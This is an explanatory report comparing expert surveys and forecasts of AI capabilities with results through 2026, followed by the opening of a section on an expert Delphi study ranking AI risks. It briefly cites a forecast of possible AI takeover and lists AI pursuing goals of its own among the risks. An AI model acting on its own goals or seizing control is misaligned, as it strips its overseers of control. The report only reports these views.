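| Kind of ability | By 2028 | 2028 to 2030 | 2030 to 2033 | After 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Simple Python code; payment site | Learning to sort long lists | Finding and patching a security flaw | |
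| AI research | Fine-tuning a language model | | | Replicating a machine-learning paper; writing one |
| Mathematics and science | | | Putnam competition | Equations of a virtual world; publishable theorems; a long-unsolved problem |
| Language and knowledge | School history essay; three kinds of factual question; everyday translation; translating speech learned from subtitled films; telephone banking | | Translating a newly discovered language | |
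| Media and perception | Reading aloud; transcribing speech; song in a given artist's style; grouping unfamiliar objects | Video from a new angle; Top 40 song; recognising an object seen once; bestselling fiction | | |
| Games | Angry Birds; poker; StarCraft 2; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | All Atari games; any new computer game | Go with a human amount of practice; explaining a machine's moves | |
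| Physical work | | Folding laundry | Assembling LEGO; winning a 5 km race | Wiring a house |

Experts expected AI to write simple Python code first and a history essay second. Some of these early dates may be for tasks that machines could already do in 2023, because AI Impacts kept every task from its 2016 survey.

Respondents put six tasks more than ten years away. Five are research of some kind, and the sixth is an electrician's job. The respondents are researchers themselves, and they evidently thought research much harder to automate than folding laundry. This may be because they knew the difficulties of their own work better than those of a shop assistant's.

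### How the dates moved between surveys

AI Impacts asked about 32 of the tasks in identical words in 2022 and 2023. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The HLMI date moved much more over the same period, by 13 years.

Most of the individual shifts could be noise. Grace and colleagues tested each one among respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities form. Seven of the 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce. The largest shift was for bestselling fiction, where the forecast became about six years earlier. The forecast for answering questions that have no settled answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct, became five years earlier. The largest shift in the other direction was for working out the physical laws of a virtual world, where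 the forecast became about three and a half years later, but this fell just short of significance.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare, yet their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 14 years earlier. The task dates may have moved later partly because some of the 2016 dates had already passed. If researchers expected machines to do a task by 2020 and none could do it in 2023, the new date had to be later.

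AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results under a title that ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the expected dates moved earlier overall again. Even those answers are two years old, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 would probably give earlier dates today than they did then.

### Software and computer use

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours on METR's measure, meaning that it succeeds at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and members of the public by 2037.

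The institute also asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, so at the same pace it would happen by about September 2027. If it happened in 2030 instead, it would take three to four years, and the doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months to between 29 and 39 months.

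Many panellists seem to have extended the recent trend to the end of the year and then expected it to slow, perhaps because exponential trends eventually do. However, each median comes from a crowd, so no single panellist need hold both views. Some may also have expected METR's suite to run out of long tasks before anyone could measure an eight-hour horizon at 80%. The superforecasters' date implies a milder slowdown, with a doubling time of 10 to 20 months.

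Others expect the trend to last longer. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said the time horizon at 50% success had doubled every four months since 2024, and planned on the assumption that this would continue. If the horizon at 80% success grew equally fast, Mythos's successors would have passed eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

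The panel was also too cautious about competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports panellists' forecasts, collected in November and December 2025, of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

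That miss is smaller than it sounds because the hard section had only 15 problems at the time, according to a comment under the institute's post, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. The experts had in effect forecast two solved problems in 2026 and five by 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Still, a five-year forecast that comes true within weeks is a bad one, even on a small test. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

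ESPAI respondents expected AI to take longer to find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software than to do any other software task in the survey. Of the 33 tasks they expected within ten years, this one came last, after even the robot race. They may have pictured the work of a competent security engineer rather than the repair of one trivial flaw.

### Mathematics and science

The 2023 respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants only in the early 2030s, and to manage the two harder mathematical tasks after 2033. One of these tasks requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for the top journals, and to choose which theorems to prove. The expected date for that task barely changed between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT launched in that period.

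The other task was to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. On the survey's chart it comes after HLMI, and therefore after 2047. This order is consistent with the definition of HLMI, which only requires machines to do every task better than human workers. No human worker had solved these problems, and a respondent could reasonably think that no person or machine would ever be able to solve some of them.

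Experts on the LEAP panel were more hopeful in 2025, but they disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% (presumably "at least 81%" and "at most 30%"). AI has since solved one of these problems.

The ESPAI list includes little science outside mathematics and machine learning. The closest is the virtual-world task, in which a machine explores a simulated environment, experiments with an object such as a ball, and writes down the equations that govern the object's motion. Respondents put this just beyond 2033, the earliest of the six distant tasks. Nothing on the list involves a laboratory, a patient or a chemical, which is a serious gap when using it to assess biological risks.

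### Writing, media and forecasting

Respondents expected AI to master most writing and media tasks early. By 2028 it would produce recordings that an expert listener couldn't tell from a voice actor's, and songs that experienced fans couldn't tell from new ones by Taylor Swift. They also expected it to handle telephone banking in the same period "without annoying customers more than humans".

The forecast date for bestselling fiction was a few years later, although it had moved further than the date for any other task. Length is a plausible reason for the delay, since a novel has to hold together for several hundred pages rather than the few of a history essay, but the task's wording also allows a short story.

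Researchers expected AI systems to write convincingly on almost any subject years before they could reliably explain their own choices. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices from a correct explanation that people could understand. Of those who answered, 61% put the chance below 40%, and only 5% put it above 90%. For 2043, the median answer rose to about 50%.

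None of the 39 tasks asks a machine to forecast events, even though forecasting has unusually clear rules for keeping score.

### Physical work

Experts expected AI to fold laundry between 2028 and 2030, earlier than any other physical task. They expected it to assemble any LEGO set and outrun the fastest people over 5 km of city streets in the early 2030s. The expected date for the race had come forward by about three and a half years since 2022, while the dates for laundry and LEGO had barely changed.

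Wiring a new house was the only physical task that respondents expected to be more than ten years away. The machine would get a one-sentence instruction and the information a human electrician would need, then have to do the job without help. Houses differ, and a wiring mistake can start a fire, so it makes sense that respondents expected this later than laundry.

A smaller group answered questions about whole occupations. They expected retail salespeople to become fully automatable first, then truck drivers and, much later, surgeons. The predicted date for truck drivers did not change between 2022 and 2023. Surgeons come after HLMI on the chart, another case where questions about jobs got later dates than questions about tasks.

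LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so its AGI date doesn't indicate when panellists expect robots to do that work. A panellist could consistently expect AGI in 2035 and robot electricians in 2060.

### AI research

Automated AI research is a separate category because it could bring forward every other date. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to fine-tune a model by 2028, replicate a published machine-learning study after 2033, and write a publishable one later still. They expected full automation of their own occupation after 2047, even though that estimate was 25 years earlier than the one from a year before.

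AI Impacts gave survey respondents an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance within thirty years.

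One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* would count it as a concrete milestone if an AI proposed a new method of post-training (the training after a model has learned from a large body of text) and showed that it worked on a fairly large model. The participant expected improvements to the initial training to come later because "the feedback loop is a lot slower". This is one of the better arguments for later dates, since even an AI that has ideas a hundred times faster than a person must wait for experiments to finish, unless it can learn as much from smaller ones.

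In its 2025 wave, LEAP approached the subject indirectly by having panellists forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032, and experts, superforecasters and the public all gave 5% by the end of 2027. Such companies would presumably rely on AI for most of their work, including much of their research. However, a financial bubble can also produce high valuations, and some panellists thought one was already under way.

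In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a much earlier date. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down much. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

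The change rests mainly on one estimate. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8), which is five months ahead of their scenario. If AI is already speeding up the work that produces better AI, they have good reason to expect further acceleration.

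But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The same arithmetic gives a multiplier of 1.2 at 1.3 and 2.4 at 3. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is now a serious possibility, but calling it likely requires more confidence in the middle of METR's range than METR expressed.

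### Human-level ability across the board

The ESPAI forecast that gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027. Grace and colleagues estimated a date indirectly as well, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what share of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same speed. On this basis the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042, though most respondents thought that progress was speeding up.

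Other forecasters had already given earlier dates for roughly similar milestones. Grace and colleagues list a 2023 median forecast of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. This forecast usually appears as "AGI by 2050", which leaves out the condition. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% for those years, and the chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is crude because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that the typical expert saw somewhat less than a one-in-five chance of AGI within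 ten years. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

These dates are surprisingly late for a panel that expected AI to complete day-long software tasks by 2030. The panel's demanding definition of AGI, which extends far beyond software, probably explains much of the gap.

The same panellists did come to expect a slightly greater impact from AI between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The institute had them rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants changed their rating by a point or less.

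*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several individual forecasts that moved much further after METR's estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, now expects it by 2030, largely because of how fast AI advanced in mathematics. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also includes a section on the many sceptics.

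Headlines gave even shorter timelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts as saying that superintelligence may arrive "as soon as next year". This phrase describes the early end of a forecast, and someone could use it while thinking arrival in 2027 quite unlikely. It is therefore not comparable to the LEAP experts' 2050, which is a median.

AI has begun to accelerate its own development, which favours the shorter dates and which the LEAP panel could not fully take into account in the spring. Recent experience also favours them. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. But large experiments still take time, and AI can improve quickly at tasks with clear answers while remaining unreliable at others.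 The LEAP medians from spring are probably too late, especially for software. It is much less clear that the November forecasts are right, because people revised them within days of a single striking report.

The final table lists the main forecasts as originally made. In the last column, "yes" means that as of December 2026 the forecast date had not arrived and the question was still open. "No" means that AI had already reached the milestone. "Unclear" means that the answer depends on measurements or on how one reads the wording.

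| Capability | Forecast | Who and when | Still about the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a payment site; fine-tune a language model | 50% by 2028 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | No |
| Song indistinguishable from a given artist's | 50% by about 2027 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Unclear |
| Bestselling fiction | 50% by about 2030 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Unclear |
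| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 50% between 2028 and 2030 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Yes |
| Match the best Putnam entrants; find and patch a security flaw | 50% between 2030 and 2033 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | No |
| Wire a house | 50% after 2033 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Yes |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 50% after 2047 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | No |
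| Explain its own decisions truthfully | 61% of respondents put the chance for 2028 below 40% | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Yes |
| HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Yes |
| 33% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro | End of 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, November–December 2025 | No |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | End of 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Unclear |
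| 80% time horizon of eight hours | 50% by 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Unclear |
| AGI, if most of the panel recognises it before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Yes |
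| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Patel, as reported by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Yes |

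## How the forecasts compare with what has happened

Most people who forecast AI progress in 2024 and 2025 underestimated it. In the broadest review so far, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

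Todd also sits on the LEAP panel and scored forecasts made there in August 2025. One was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected the best AI score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was actually 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

A miss of 62 percentage points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a miss on another. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) uses a better measure, the *pace of progress*. For a single milestone, the pace is the time the forecaster expected it to take divided by the time it took. A pace of 1 means that progress matches the forecast, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. After 13 months, AI models had nearly reached the FrontierMath score that Todd forecast for 2030.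 Todd expected that progress to take at least 49 months, so the pace was almost 4.

Todd forecast that AI systems would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. They reached 53% a year before that, though this figure probably covers more than the hard section, where GPT-5.2 scored 33%. AI had already reached the panel's typical forecast of about three hours on METR's 80% time horizon, and Todd's own forecast of six hours still seemed on track in October.

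The forecasts were closer on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

### The largest miss

Mathematics surprised forecasters most. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

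Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) recount in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an OpenAI system also disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map can be reversed, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with finding it. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October.

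A median of 2054 still allows some chance of an early solution. On the simplest curve, where the chance that the problem is still unsolved halves every 30 years, the typical researcher's forecast would give about a 4% chance of a solution within the 21 months it took. Bad luck could explain a 4% event but not hundreds of solutions in a few months, so the researchers must have misjudged how AI was developing.

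Other forecasters did only slightly better. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would either solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

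Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. Two tests from autumn 2026 suggest that the gap is real, though AI sometimes crosses it. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems that people had already solved in at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts graded the results. The best system solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven for a total of $36.

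Adamczewski and Bloom instead chose 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed each model $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about evidence from announced solutions: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the AI systems tried or what the attempts cost.

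Tao's point matters a great deal for judging how reliably AI does mathematics. But it doesn't make the 2054 forecast right, because the survey asked when AI would solve a famous problem, and one success is enough, whatever it took.

### Forecasting as a capability

The ESPAI tasks do not include forecasting, but the fifth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, covered it. Respondents predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of a group of superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033.

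The institute's summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the panellists' reasons. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement does. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one might eventually beat the human score by luck.

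Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its criticisms of the benchmark are fair. They don't make the summary wrong about the dates. Readers need both the dates and the criticisms, because a person can expect AI to pass a test soon and still think it a poor test.

Later in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. One of them, Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Matching superforecasters is slightly less than beating them, but it came well before even the date the superforecasters had predicted.

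The objection about the 2024 baseline doesn't apply to contests run by Metaculus, the forecasting site, because people and bots forecast the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the ten best bots. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, put the probability of a lead that large arising by chance at 0.00001, and found no significant improvement in the bots since the previous quarter. Someone who extended that trend would have expected the professionals to stay ahead for years.

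But the bots have improved since. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses, finds that the professionals are still more accurate on Metaculus questions, but that the bots are almost as accurate as the site's community prediction, which pools users' forecasts. On ForecastBench, the median member of the public fell from second to 22nd in about a year as AI systems moved up.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, against 36 for top professionals, and expected parity about six months later. Parity could come sooner, because the estimate assumes that the extra software built around a model puts it only nine months ahead of the bare model. That figure was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it too low. A few top superforecasters were no longer confident that they could beat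 the bots. None of these contests covers forecasts ten years ahead, so they are little evidence of whether an AI system would have done better than the researchers on the date for a Millennium problem.

### Forecasts that were right, or too fast

The phrase "almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast how far AI would get by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

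| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
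| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These people expected FrontierMath to reach 40% within the year, while Todd, forecasting some months later, expected only 32% by the end of the following year. So a reasonably accurate forecast was possible at the time, though it is less clear why. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than the rest of the group, so a general belief in fast progress doesn't seem to explain the accuracy.

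The group did worse on risk. It also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger level that it assigns to its models in several areas. For yes-or-no questions like these, forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose, so the average score is

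[(1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.65)² + (1 − 0.30)²] / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the score is no reason to trust the group's forecasts of danger as much as its forecasts of benchmarks. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

Some well-known forecasts were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four were too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which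 are presumably bolder than most, so its success rate of one in five doesn't represent forecasters in general.

The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast, though by much less. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was at about 65% of the forecast pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The best models that month reached a little over two hours.

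Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In November 2026, Stanford's AI100 study still concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way" (reported in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). This is compatible with the surprise over revenue, because an extra $100 billion a year is huge for two young companies but only about 0.3% of the US economy.

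AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. Naam finds that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. Someone whose benchmark forecasts were too low could therefore still have been right about how useful AI would be at work.

The tally of slow forecasts should also be discounted because forecasts that are too slow can be identified sooner than those that are too fast. If a forecaster gives 2035 for something that happens in 2026, the mistake is clear in 2026, but if it happens in 2050, the mistake isn't clear until 2035. An early review therefore finds more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could score only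 69 of 111 questions because the rest had not yet resolved clearly. Prieto measured *bias*, whether forecasts lean one way, separately from *accuracy*, how close they come. Reviewers could remove much of the distortion by waiting for all questions with fixed dates to close before scoring any of them. Todd counted several that close only at the end of 2026.

The questions also overlap. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to do well on the other three benchmarks too, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general ability. This correlation also lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A forecaster who guesses the general trend correctly will therefore look good on all five. If the errors on the five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8, together they would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent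 questions (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8)). Results on revenue, robots, employment and forecasting contests are therefore better evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than another mathematics benchmark would be.

### Why so many forecasts were slow

Todd gives two main causes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI progress would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and Todd often guessed about halfway between them. By Greenblatt's figures, METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, but every 135 days in 2025. Starting from GPT-5's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, the slow trend leads to 12 hours by the end of 2026, 500 days later, and the fast one to 30. Averaging the number of doublings for a halfway forecast gives 19 hours, which the fast trend would reach three months before the end of 2026.

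Cotra did much the same in January 2026. The older trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes raising this to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was the true trend. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous best model. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

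Guessing halfway between two trends is sensible when they seem equally likely, but every forecast uses the same guess, so the forecasts all turn out wrong together. Guessing halfway also rules out a trend faster than both, and Todd admits giving too little weight to further acceleration.

The other cause is misreading a logarithmic curve. A score that rises steadily on a logarithmic scale takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every half-year expects 10% two years after the start, while one who doubles the score expects 32%. A score cannot exceed 100%, so above the middle of the scale it is better to extrapolate the odds of success, as METR's curve does.

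Neither cause explains the mathematics forecasts very well. Todd's forecast for Millennium problems was low partly because of a belief about what would be hard for AI. Extrapolating trends more carefully would not have corrected that belief.

### Using an old survey today

An old survey is still useful after some corrections. The first is to check which of its milestones AI has reached, using the original wording. Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) shows why the wording matters. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. If an AI solved a problem in 2026, the question could therefore stay open for years.

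For milestones that AI has not reached, the early part of the forecast no longer applies. If *F*(*t*) is the original chance of arrival by year *t*, the chance now is

[*F*(*t*) − *F*(now)] / [1 − *F*(now)]

ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It is almost 2027, and HLMI has not arrived. If it doesn't arrive by then and nothing else has changed, the chance by 2047 falls to 40/90, or about 44%.

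The next correction is to rescale the remaining dates by the pace of progress, which is the forecast time to a milestone divided by the actual time. If a survey from year *S* gave the date *D*, the new date is *S* + (*D* − *S*) / pace. The pace should be estimated from similar abilities, using milestones that AI has missed as well as those it has met. In October 2023, respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in six to ten years. It took at most about three, so the pace in mathematics was at least 2. They expected AI to fold laundry in four to seven years, and after just over three it has not reached that milestone. The pace for physical work is therefore probably no higher than about 2, and could be well below that.

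HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the kind of ability that progresses most slowly. At a pace of 2, the 23 years from the survey to 2047 shrink to about 12, which moves HLMI to around 2035, while at a pace of 1 the date stays at 2047. This estimate is rough because it bases the limiting pace on a single household chore and assumes that the pace will hold. Still, it makes HLMI a possibility within ten years, which the original median would have excluded.

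The last correction is to widen the range, because forecasters' ranges have often been too narrow. A forecaster's 80% ranges should contain about four in five results. If they have contained fewer, a reader can widen them until they would have contained that many. Recent errors suggest widening the early end more, at least for software and mathematics. Wide ranges have already been useful on the Metaculus question, where the median forecast was December 2035 but the 17 forecasters also gave about a one in four chance to a date before 2030.

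The range should also cover disagreement between methods. Sarma and colleagues report that the central dates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. The measures behind such models also have problems. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company could do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now also extrapolate revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. A date on which all these methods agree deserves more confidence than one based on a single method.

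## How expert panels rank the risks

The most detailed expert ratings of harm from AI come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The team asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks was likely to be by 2030. The experts gave one risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by then.

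The team published the study in June 2026, but the experts answered between September and November 2025. Their answers therefore predate the AI advances of 2026, including those in mathematics that surprised most forecasters.

### Three rounds of questions

The team used the *Delphi method*, an anonymous survey with several rounds. Between rounds, experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Researchers at RAND developed the method early in the Cold War. In an experiment they published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US arms production by a given amount. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or very confident expert to sway the others, and reading others' reasons helps anyone who misunderstood a definition.

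In the first round, in September 2025, the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings in writing. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers along with the anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. In November they could change them again after seeing the October results, the comments, and an AI-written summary of the comments on each risk. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. To save the experts time, the team pre-filled their earlier answers, which also made keeping an answer easier than changing it.

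To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The largest group, 102 people, worked at universities, while 12 worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies. They came from 37 countries, but about 79% of those who named a region were in North America or Europe.

The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 or so participants presumably came through a public sign-up form or the team's professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do. AI Impacts could reduce this problem in ESPAI by not mentioning risk in its invitation, but a team looking for risk specialists could hardly do that.

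The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include biased decisions, loss of privacy, fraud, unemployment, cyberattacks and AI that pursues goals of its own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was. The team defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here.

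| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

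The other eight kinds include damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. For democracy, the catastrophic level is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

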